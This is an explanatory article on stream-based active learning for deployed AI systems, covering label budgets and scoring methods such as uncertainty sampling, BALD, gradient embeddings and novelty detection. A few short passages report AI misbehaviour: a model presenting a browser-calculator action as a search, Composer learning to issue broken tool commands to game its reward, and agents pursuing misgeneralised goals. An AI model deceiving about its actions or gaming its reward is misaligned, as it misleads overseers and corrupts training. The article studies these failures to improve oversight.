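# Choosing which live AI interactions to label: stream-based active learning in deployment

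## What does it mean to choose which live interactions to label?

Stream-based active learning is a family of methods for deciding which cases in a stream of data are worth the expense of labelling, as each one arrives. In a deployed AI system, each case is an interaction, meaning a single exchange or task with an input and an output. An expert or a paid rater can examine an interaction and label it, for instance as "failure" or "no failure", or by judging which of two responses is better. The developer retrains the system on these labels, deploys the new version and repeats the process.

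A developer can pay to label only a tiny fraction of live interactions. The number of labels it can pay for in a given period is its label budget. To choose which interactions to label, the developer needs a score and a query rule. The score is a number, computed without the label, that estimates how useful the label would be. The query rule uses the score to decide whether to request the label or let the interaction pass. The simplest alternative is random selection, which gives every interaction the same chance of being labeled and is the baseline for any claimed savings.

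Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models*, state the problem formally. In each of $T$ rounds, a query arrives with a set of candidate answers and the model picks one. The learner then either requests the correct answer or skips it, with at most $B = \beta T$ requests in total, where $\beta$ is the fraction of rounds that can be labeled. The same setup can serve other purposes. In *Which LLM to pick?* (2026), the labels are used to identify the best of several language models, without retraining any of them. When the purpose is retraining, a label is worth requesting only if it changes what the model does later.

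### Why live traffic needs labels

Developers label plenty of data before release, but they cannot predict everything users will ask. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes deployed models as facing an open-ended stream of tasks and demands that no controlled training could anticipate. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who wanted a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the assistant supplied code that deleted whole rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and reported losing everything.

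Replaying old conversations through a new model before release catches some of this. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations and found that replay would have exposed "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. But the researchers did not expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and old conversations may not resemble what people do with a more capable model.

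Unfamiliar inputs can also expose a model that learned the wrong goal. Two goals may produce the same behaviour on all the training data and different behaviour only on inputs that the training data lacked. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title as the term for when a model competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct. One of the paper's game agents, trained on short episodes in which monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. Training on longer episodes with monster-free stretches fixed this. Live traffic can supply the kinds of inputs that training lacked, provided that someone labels them.

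But retraining happens only after the model has produced bad outputs, so it suits systems in which a few of them don't do lasting damage before the next version is released. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents learned continually while it chopped trees for reward. It usually cut down every tree before it learned to chop sustainably, and where the trees could not grow back, it could not recover.

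Users also leave free signals. Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and ships an improved version as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. At first, the team discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Because those examples never earned a negative reward, the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. A free signal only approximates what the developer cares about, and training exploits the difference. Paid labels measure it more directly, which is a reason to buy some even when free signals are plentiful.

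AI models can now do much of the work of reviewing conversations. Sheahan had reasoning models search millions of conversations for those in which the user's mood worsened, and work out whether the assistant had caused it. Models that can review this much traffic are a good source of scores, but Sheahan still measured them against labels from human experts, which remain scarce.

### Streams, pools and invented queries

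Much of the research on active learning assumes a pool, a fixed collection of unlabelled cases that can all be compared before any are labelled. The learner ranks the whole collection, requests labels for the top few, retrains and ranks again. In a stream, it must decide whether to request a label for each case before seeing the later ones. *Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) compares this to the secretary problem, in which a manager must accept or reject each applicant at the interview, before meeting the rest. When an interaction with a high score arrives early in the day, there is no way to tell whether it will be the best of the day or the first of thousands like it.

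A learner can also generate its own cases and request labels for them. The supply is then unlimited, but some of these cases make no sense to a labeller, such as an image halfway between a letter and a number. For a deployed system, generated cases also reflect guesses, produced by people or models, about what users might do, while a major reason to label live traffic is to find what nobody thought of.

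Stream and pool methods overlap in practice. Cacciarelli and Kulahci distinguish single-pass methods, which decide on each case at once, from window-based methods, which collect a batch, label its best few cases and move on. A developer that keeps a day's logs and picks from them every night is using a one-day window. The next day's traffic will still differ. A change in the mix of requests or in the standard for a correct answer is called drift. Drift can alter the scale of the scores, so a threshold that selected 2,000 interactions a day in March might select 200 or 20,000 in June.

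### From selective sampling to AI safety

The idea goes back to neural-network research in the late 1980s. Atlas, Cohn and Ladner (1989), in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, proposed training a network on examples from regions it had not yet learned, for problems where drawing an example takes almost no effort compared with labelling it. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) developed the proposal more fully in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. They separated drawing an unlabelled point from obtaining its label, and had the learner request labels for only some of the points it drew. They mentioned speech recognition as a natural use, because recordings are plentiful and labelling them is laborious.

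The points worth labeling are those in the region of uncertainty, where at least two of the rules that the learner could adopt disagree even though both fit every label so far. Suppose the rule to be learned is a rectangle in the plane, with positive points inside it and negative points outside. After a few labels, some points lie inside every rectangle that fits the data and others lie outside all of them, so labeling those points would add nothing. A label from the band in between always rules out at least one of those rectangles. A random point falls in the band with a probability equal to the band's share of the data, and that share shrinks as learning goes on, so random labeling becomes more and more wasteful.

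Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of data. Querying wherever one trained network gives an output between 0.1 and 0.9 is an easy substitute, but it can miss areas where the network is confidently wrong. Cohn and colleagues illustrated this with positive points that formed two separate areas. The initial random sample happened to include none from the right-hand area, so the network was confidently negative there. Ten rounds of querying went to the left half of the plane, and the right-hand area stayed undiscovered. To avoid this, they looked for two concepts that both fitted the data, one as general as possible and one as specific as possible, and queried where the two disagreed.

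The setting entered AI safety through reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training episode, so the paper proposed training in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is still judged on all of them. The agent might see the reward on a random subset of episodes or request it where it would learn the most, and the paper considered requests the most interesting version. When the reward is hidden, the agent would use easily measured proxies, such as visible dirt on the floor, and would have to learn when to rely on them.

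Buying one large set of labels at the start is not enough. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay on making better use of human judgement, explains that people's judgements of a system's own answers are specific to that system. Retraining changes the answers, so the developer then needs new judgements.

### Preference labels and two kinds of uncertainty

Many requests have no single correct response, and people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of human ratings. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, and that choice is a preference label. A reward model learns from many such labels to predict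 how good a response is. It is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, which guides the training of the deployed system.

The usual link between the number and the label is the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

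Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability, and preference labels can't determine the rewards' absolute level. This matters for finding failures, because a labeller who compares two dreadful answers will still prefer one of them, and the label won't show that both were bad.

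A reward model may predict a 50% chance that one response is better than another for two reasons. The responses may be about equally good, so that labellers would split evenly however many the developer asked. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the label itself and which more labels do not remove. Or the model may have seen no prompts of this kind, and a few labels would move its prediction to 5% or 95%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, so a developer who uses a score that doesn't separate the two is liable to spend much of the labelling budget on comparisons that more labels won't settle.

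One way to separate these two kinds of uncertainty is to use an ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same task. If five reward models all put the probability near 50%, the pair is probably a toss-up. If their predictions range from 10% to 90%, the data don't yet determine the answer and a label would help. The region of uncertainty in Cohn and colleagues' paper uses the same idea. They assumed labels without noise, so any disagreement among the rules that fitted the data was epistemic.

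### A million interactions and 2,000 labels

Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 interactions a day, 1,495 of them are failures, and the developer can pay for 2,000 labels. A score flags 10,000 interactions, including 1,000 of the failures.

| | Interactions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 495 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,495 | about 1 in 670 |

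The figures are hypothetical, but a milder version of the same pattern has appeared in real traffic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), about 40% of actively selected samples had an undesired label, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

If the developer labels 2,000 interactions drawn at random from the whole day's traffic, they will find about 3 failures on average (2,000 × 1,495 / 1,000,000), and on roughly one day in twenty they will find none. If they instead draw the 2,000 at random from the 10,000 flagged interactions, they will find 200 failures on average (2,000 × 1,000 / 10,000). Random selection from all traffic would need about 134,000 labels a day to match that.

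Whether labelling these failures improves the next version of the system depends on two things that their number doesn't show. The first is how varied the 200 failures are. They could be 200 different faults, or 200 instances of one fault that a dozen labels would have been enough to correct. The second is what happens to the 495 failures that the score never flags. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described this danger using the example of a medical classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case for inspection. Labelling only flagged interactions would miss all 495 even if the budget grew to cover the full 10,000, and the failure rate among labelled interactions could fall to zero while the unflagged failures continued every day. Random selection finds fewer failures overall, but it would find about one of the unflagged ones a day.

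## How is an interaction scored for how much its label would teach?

Ideally, a score would measure how much labeling an interaction would reduce the system's future errors. Nobody can compute this for a neural network. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the calculation requires the true probability of each label, which is what the developer is trying to learn, and a separately retrained model for every candidate interaction and every label it might receive. With a million interactions a day and two possible labels, the developer would have to retrain the model two million times to score one day's interactions.

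Practical scores therefore measure something easier to compute that tends to accompany a useful label. Uncertainty sampling measures how unsure one model is of its prediction, while ensemble disagreement measures how much several models' predictions differ. Expected model change estimates how much a label would change the model's parameters, and novelty detection measures how different an interaction is from the labelled data.

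Most of the examples below use a failure classifier, a model that outputs the probability $p$ that an expert would label an interaction a failure. The same formulas work for a reward model if $p$ is the probability that a labeller prefers the first of two responses.

### Uncertainty sampling

Suppose a model gives each possible label $i$ a probability $p_i$, and write $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the largest and second-largest of them. Three scores are common:

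$$\text{least confidence} = 1 - p_{(1)}, \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A high least-confidence score, high entropy, or a low margin indicates an uncertain prediction. Entropy is measured in bits and is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when two labels are equally likely.

The three scores can rank interactions differently. Suppose a classifier sorts interactions into "fine", "unhelpful" and "harmful". It gives interaction A probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and interaction B probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Least confidence is 0.50 for both, because it uses only the top probability. The margin is 0.01 for A and 0.25 for B, so margin sampling would choose A. Entropy is 1.07 bits for A and 1.5 bits for B, so entropy sampling would choose B. Margin sampling suits a developer who wants fewer wrong classifications, since the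 new label may settle which of the two most likely labels is correct, while entropy sampling suits one who needs all the probabilities to be accurate. With only two possible labels, all three scores give the same ranking, with the interaction closest to 50% first.

The main weakness of uncertainty sampling is that it doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty, which more labels can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which they can't, so it favours unanswerable questions. If experts split evenly on whether a blunt reply to a medical question counts as a failure, a well-trained classifier will keep giving such replies a probability of 0.5, the highest possible uncertainty. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a known problem with entropy-based selection, which can keep returning to regions where the labels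 are noisy.

Uncertainty sampling can also explore too little. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) warns that a learner whose boundary between the labels is in the wrong place may keep choosing cases near that boundary without improving. Uncertainty sampling also passes over confident errors, because they get low scores by definition.

### Measuring uncertainty in a language model

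A failure classifier outputs the probability used in the formulas. A language model that writes free text has no short list of possible answers to assign probabilities to. It instead outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so developers have to build an uncertainty score from those probabilities or from the finished text.

Token entropy is the option that needs the least computation. The developer computes the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token at each position in the answer, then averages the results. The model has already calculated these probabilities, so the score adds almost no computation. But *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, points out that token-level measures are biased by the length of the answer and can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They also mix up uncertainty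 about wording with uncertainty about meaning. For example, a model may split its probability between "Cyril Ramaphosa" and "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa", which are the same answer.

The opposite mistake is also possible. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes that a model may be confident about each token and still unsure of its answer. Suppose a model gives two names equal probability at the first token of a ten-token answer, and that token almost completely determines the rest. The entropy is 1 bit at the first position and about 0 at the other nine, so the average is only about 0.1 bits, even though the model was equally likely to give the other name.

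Sampling several answers to the same prompt avoids this. If the answers are short and have a standard form, as in mathematics, the developer can count how often each one appears and take the entropy of those frequencies, a method that *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses as a baseline. For free text, semantic entropy adds a step. A second model checks whether each answer implies the other, and answers that imply each other go into one group. The score is the entropy over the groups:

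$$H_{\text{semantic}} = -\sum_{c} q_c \log_2 q_c,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of the answers in group $c$. With five answers, it runs from 0 bits if they all mean the same to 2.32 bits if they all differ. Three answers naming Ramaphosa and two naming Zuma give 0.97 bits, however each one is worded. The price is that the model must answer every scored interaction several more times.

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, which takes little compute but is often uninformative. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that handle both images and text. Of the readable replies, 80.7% stated the maximum confidence whether or not the answer was right. If four-fifths of interactions tie for the lowest uncertainty, the score can't rank them. In addition, 9.6% of all responses were unreadable, and larger models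 solved neither problem.

The same comparison found that a model's self-assessment is more useful when the developer asks whether the answer is correct and reads the probability that the model gives to "true", instead of the text it writes. This method is called P(true). A sampling method related to semantic entropy, with ten answers per question, did best for 11 of the 12 models. P(true) came second and caught up on the largest models. The best token-level score, which needs no extra answers, trailed the sampling method by only 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of right from wrong answers.

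*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rewording the question does not dependably fix overconfident replies, though combining stated confidence with sampling can help. The different measures of confidence are also not interchangeable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them in 16 combinations of task and prompt. Stated confidence rose with token-probability confidence in 15 of them, but its relation to entropy over the answer options was weaker and often the opposite of what would be expected. Two developers who both say they "label the uncertain cases" may therefore be labelling quite different interactions.

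These comparisons also don't quite test what active learning needs, because they measure whether a score predicts that an answer is wrong. A wrong answer is worth labelling for retraining only if the model can learn from the correction.

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble can help distinguish an interaction that is inherently ambiguous from one the model has too little data to judge. In *Query by committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training several models on the same data and choosing the next query where they disagreed most. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992), Freund, Seung and colleagues analysed a two-model committee that filters a random stream of inputs, which is also the setting a deployed system works in.

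With preference labels, each member of the ensemble votes for one of two responses. If a fraction $v$ votes for the first response, the variance of the vote is $v(1-v)$, which is 0 when the members are unanimous and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses this score, following *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The 2017 paper trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games from people's comparisons of short clips, and chose the clips on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. It describes this selection method as a crude approximation and reports that it made performance worse on some tasks.

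Vote counting is crude in that it ignores how confident each member is. Members at 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 all predict something close to a coin toss, while members at 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 make confident, opposite predictions, but both groups count as a two-against-two split.

Mutual information takes this into account. Houlsby and colleagues called their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. For an ensemble of $M$ members that predict $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with mean $\bar p$, the score is

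$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a two-way prediction. In words, it is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions.

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 | 1 bit | 0.9997 bits | 0.0003 bits |
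| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The mean prediction is 0.5 in every row, so entropy alone would rank the three interactions equally. Subtracting the members' own entropy removes the uncertainty that their predictions assign to the label itself. The remainder is uncertainty about which member is right, which a label can reduce.

The 0.71 bits measure how much the label would reduce uncertainty about which of the four members is right. If the members are treated as four equally likely hypotheses, each starts with a 25% chance of being right, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. If an expert then labels the interaction a failure, the members that predicted 0.95 become 19 times as likely as those that predicted 0.05, so the chances change to 47.5%, 47.5%, 2.5% and 2.5%. The entropy is now 1.29 bits, which is 0.71 lower. A "no failure" label removes the same amount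 but favors the other two members. If all four members had predicted 0.5, either label would have left each of them at 25%.

Calculating the score this way requires updating the hypotheses for every possible label of every candidate. Houlsby and colleagues pointed out that the rearranged formula gives the same number from the predictions alone. They also extended the method to preferences by treating a pair of items as a single input to a two-way classifier.

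*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that BALD is the optimal score for choosing one label in one round when the aim is to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters. But a developer wants fewer errors on real traffic, and some parameters have little effect on those errors. Retraining after every label is also impractical for a large network, so people usually take a whole batch of the highest-scoring cases, as *BatchBALD* (2019) describes. This amounts to adding up the scores as if no two labels gave overlapping information. In the example above, two identical interactions would score 0.71 bits each, or 1.43 together, but after the first label the second would add only about 0.17 bits. A batch of 2,000 could consist largely of such repeats.

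An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for scoring. Developers reduce this by putting many small output layers, or heads, on one shared network; Asghari and colleagues' reward model has 100. Another shortcut is dropout, in which the developer runs one network several times with different random parts switched off and treats the runs as members. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) needs only one trained reward model. It uses a Laplace approximation to estimate how far the model's parameters could move while still fitting the data, then uses that estimate to calculate the variance of the predicted chance that one response beats another. A setting called $\alpha$ determines how often the method compares uncertain pairs and how often it compares strong responses with each other.

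All of these methods miss errors that the members share. Models trained on the same labels can agree on a wrong answer, and heads on a shared network also lack any information that the network fails to represent. When the members agree in this way, their mutual information is close to 0.

Researchers also disagree about whether a developer should avoid toss-ups at all. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that pairs of responses with nearly equal rewards are the informative ones. They aim to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair, which depends only on the sign of the reward difference. Suppose the estimated difference is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.3 and 0.5 for another. Methods that reduce overall uncertainty would label the first pair because its interval is wider. But the first response wins anywhere in that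 interval, so the label would not change the prediction, whereas the winner of the second pair is still unknown.

This is a good argument against using the width of the interval alone, but it doesn't justify plain uncertainty sampling, because a very close pair can take many labels to settle. If 52% of labellers prefer one response, the 95% margin of error shrinks to two percentage points after about 2,400 labels of that pair. Labels of related pairs can reduce that number, since Zhao and Jun's model shares its parameters across all pairs. Even so, a developer may not care which of two almost equally good responses the system gives.

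### Expected model change

Neural networks learn by gradients. For each labelled case, training computes how the loss, a measure of error, would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters accordingly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient, and its length indicates how big an update the case calls for. Expected gradient length uses this as a score. The true label is unknown, so the score averages over the possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

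$$\text{EGL}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, y; \theta) \rVert,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. *Active Learning for Speech Recognition* (2016) applies this to neural networks and shows that the score also follows from trying to reduce the variance of the model's estimates, which gives it a better foundation than the intuition that big changes are good.

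Logistic regression shows what the score rewards. The model predicts $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$, where $x$ is the input, written as a list of numbers, and $w$ is the list of weights. With the usual loss, the gradient for label $y$ is $(p - y)\,x$. There are two cases:

- With probability $p$ the label is 1, and the gradient has length $(1-p)\lVert x \rVert$.
- With probability $1-p$ the label is 0, and the gradient has length $p\,\lVert x \rVert$.

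The average is therefore

$$p(1-p)\lVert x \rVert + (1-p)p\,\lVert x \rVert = 2p(1-p)\lVert x \rVert.$$

So for logistic regression, expected gradient length is uncertainty multiplied by the size of the input. An input of size 1 scores 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.18 at $p = 0.9$. But an input of size 4 scores 0.72 at $p = 0.9$, so it would be chosen before the input of size 1 at $p = 0.5$. That is sensible if size reflects how much the model can learn from the input. But if one feature has large units, such as a message's length in characters, the developer will buy labels for long messages, though rescaling the features helps. Unanswerable questions also score highly, as they do with entropy, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5 whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

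The result also applies to preference labels. Liu and colleagues show that a reward model whose last step is a weighted sum of features amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, so the "size of the input" is the distance between the responses. When the predicted preference is 50%, two very different answers score high, while two near-copies score close to 0. Entropy is the same for both pairs, though for most purposes comparing the different answers is a better use of a labeller's time.

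### Gradient embeddings

A gradient's length gives the size of an update but not its direction. Two interactions that would push the parameters in the same direction are mostly redundant. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced BADGE, which uses both the length and the direction of the gradient.

BADGE first pretends that the model's most likely label $\hat y$ is correct. It then computes the gradient for the last layer only, which is far cheaper than computing it for the whole network. If $z(x)$ is the vector that enters the last layer, the part of the gradient that belongs to label $i$ is

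$$(g_x)_i = (p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = \hat y])\, z(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i = \hat y]$ is 1 for the most likely label and 0 for the others. Ash and colleagues call this vector the gradient embedding. It is short when the model is confident and longer when it is unsure, and its direction depends on both the content of the input and the labels in competition.

They proved that for any label $y$ the squared length of the gradient is

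$$\lVert g_x^y \rVert^2 = \Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y\Big)\lVert z(x) \rVert^2.$$

The gradient is shortest when $p_y$ is largest, so treating the most likely label as correct gives a lower limit on the true gradient's length. The true length can be much greater. With two labels and 90% confidence, the gradient is nine times as long as BADGE's estimate if the model turns out to be wrong. At 99% confidence, it is 99 times as long. BADGE therefore most underestimates the effect of the labels that would change the model most.

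To build a batch, BADGE picks cases one by one, each with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient embedding and that of the nearest case already picked. A near-copy of a chosen case has almost no chance of being picked. Cases the model is confident about have short embeddings that lie close together, so BADGE rarely picks many of them.

Ash and colleagues tested BADGE with three network designs, seven datasets and batches of 100 to 10,000, and it generally matched or beat the best alternative. The alternatives were less consistent, with methods that only sought variety often doing better in early rounds and methods that only used uncertainty often doing better later. A developer can't easily find out in advance which method will work, because testing each one requires buying different labels.

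BADGE compares all the candidates with each other, so it needs a pool. Saran, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the idea to a stream in a method called VeSSAL. When interaction $t$ arrives, VeSSAL computes its gradient embedding $g_t$ and requests a label with probability

$$p_t = q \cdot \frac{g_t^\top \hat\Sigma_t^{-1} g_t}{\operatorname{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma_t^{-1} A_t\big)}.$$

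Here $q$ is the fraction of the stream that the developer wants to label. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_t$ is the sum of $g g^\top$ over the cases chosen so far, plus a small constant that keeps it invertible, so it records which directions those cases already cover. $A_t$ is the average of $g g^\top$ over all cases seen, chosen or not. The numerator is large when the gradient is long and points in a direction that few chosen cases share. The denominator estimates the average numerator across the stream, so the query probabilities average out at $q$.

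Suppose gradients have two coordinates, and the chosen cases have contributed 100 along the first and 4 along the second. A new gradient of length 2 gets a numerator of 4/100 = 0.04 if it lies along the first coordinate and 4/4 = 1 if it lies along the second. If the average is 0.2 and the developer wants to label 0.2% of traffic, the first interaction has a 0.04% chance of getting a label and the second a 1% chance. VeSSAL updates $\hat\Sigma_t$ as soon as it selects an interaction, before it is labeled or the model is retrained, so a similar interaction that arrives a minute later already has a lower chance.

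Saran and colleagues compared VeSSAL with methods that could inspect all the unlabelled data before choosing. They used three standard image datasets and a set of images of household objects that people had labelled through an augmented-reality headset. Only BADGE did better overall. This was still true when they sorted the images to create artificial drift or presented the headset images in their original order, although VeSSAL then fell slightly further behind BADGE. In a first round of ten labels on the headset data, VeSSAL chose only one type of object more than once, while a method that picked images at regular intervals chose the same things repeatedly.

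The test was somewhat easier than a live stream. Images that VeSSAL skipped in one round came back in the next, and the researchers used the known number of images to adjust the labelling rate as they went. The networks were also small image classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and produces hundreds of them in an answer, so its gradient embedding would be enormous. VeSSAL is much easier to apply to a failure classifier or reward model that takes the interaction as input, because those have only one or two outputs.

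### Novelty detection

All the scores so far depend on the model's predictions. Novelty scores ignore the predictions and measure how far an interaction is from what people have already labelled. The developer passes each interaction through a network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. The simplest score is the distance to the nearest labelled embedding:

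$$d(x) = \min_{i \,\in\, \text{labelled}} \lVert z(x) - z(x_i) \rVert.$$

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, but labelled data usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Cacciarelli and Kulahci give it as an example of a way to seek out cases far from the labelled ones. If $\mu$ is the mean of the labelled embeddings and $S$ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, the distance is

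$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(z(x) - \mu)^\top S^{-1} (z(x) - \mu)}.$$

Suppose one direction roughly tracks the length of a request and has a standard deviation of 10, while another tracks how much legal language it uses and has a standard deviation of 1. A request 10 units from the mean in the length direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 and is quite ordinary, but one 10 units away in the legal direction has a distance of 10, and the labelled data contain almost nothing like it. VeSSAL's numerator has the same form as the square of this distance, but it uses gradients instead of embeddings and doesn't subtract the mean.

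Neither formula contains a predicted label or a probability, so novelty can work even when the model's predictions are unreliable. It can select points in areas like the one that Cohn and colleagues' overconfident network never queried, because points in an unlabelled area are far from the labelled ones however confident the network is.

Scoring by novelty works only if the embedding represents the relevant difference. Ash and colleagues tested Core-Set, a method that spreads its labels as widely as possible across the embedding space. It often did worse than random selection on complex data when the network's design didn't suit the task, because distances between the embeddings then meant little. Novelty scoring also misses failures on familiar kinds of request. The spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's rows was written for an ordinary request, and thousands of similar requests may already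 be labelled.

Much unusual traffic is useless to label. Live interactions include garbled text, accidental pastes and half-finished messages, and each may be unlike anything else in the traffic. A common remedy, density weighting, multiplies an interaction's score by its average similarity to a sample of recent traffic. An accidental paste with a novelty of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.01 then scores 0.009. A new type of tax question with a novelty of 0.6 and an average similarity of 0.2 scores 0.12, so it goes to a labeller first. Density weighting also lowers the scores of rare failures, which by definition resemble little of the traffic.

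### Junk that comes in groups

Density weighting assumes that junk examples are isolated, but *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found many that were not. The study covered visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about a picture. It tested eight active learning methods, including least confidence, entropy, BALD and Core-Set, with five models on four datasets. Each method started with between 5% and 50% of the pool labelled and acquired another 10% at a time. The methods made slight gains in places, but overall they failed to beat random selection, and some did worse.

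To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the data and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer at each pass. Most questions should end up with a high average probability, but 25–30% of them had a low average that hardly changed, which meant the model was not learning them. Some required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"). Others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a blanket, or had several correct answers ("What is on the shelf?"). Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers. The questions look normal individually and have many neighbours, so a density score would not remove them.

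Every family of methods they tested had its own reason to choose these questions:

- Uncertainty methods chose them because the model had low confidence in its answers.
- BALD chose them because the predictions were not only unsure but also varied between dropout runs.
- Core-Set chose them because they differed from the labelled data. The model then failed to learn a useful representation of them, so they went on looking different, and Core-Set went on choosing them.

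Random selection took the unlearnable questions in proportion to their share of the pool. The active methods selected many of them early and moved to easier questions only as fewer unlearnable ones remained.

The researchers then removed the questions that were hardest to learn and repeated the experiment. When they removed half the pool, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This is strong evidence that the outliers caused the failure. Developers can't use the same method in practice, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool, and active learning is supposed to make labeling the whole pool unnecessary.

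Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a second model, between rounds of labelling, to recognise questions that the main model can't learn. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) takes a similar approach to choosing training examples for language models. It estimates, without a label, how a model would respond to training on an example. The estimate is based on the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes as it reads a text. The paper argues that neither uncertainty nor coverage of the embedding space shows whether an example will improve the model.

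The set of unlearnable interactions also changes as models improve. A model that can read text in pictures would learn from the question about the black car, but no model can learn a single right answer to "What is on the shelf?" when several things are on it. After each major upgrade, a developer should therefore recheck which interactions it excludes. If the developer also uses the labels to find failures, interactions that the current model can't learn from may still be worth some of the budget, because users still receive those bad answers.

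The table compares the scores in terms of what they require and where they go wrong.

| Score | What it needs | Cost per interaction | What it wastes labels on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence, margin, entropy | Class probabilities from one model | Almost none | Toss-ups and near-copies | Confident errors |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Answers with many possible wordings | Doubt confined to a few tokens |
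| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a model that compares their meaning | Several extra answers | Questions with many valid answers | Errors repeated in every answer |
| Stated confidence | A reply to one extra question | One short reply | Little, as few replies express doubt | Most errors, as most replies claim certainty |
| Vote variance | An ensemble | One prediction per member | Near-toss-ups that split the vote | Errors that all members share |
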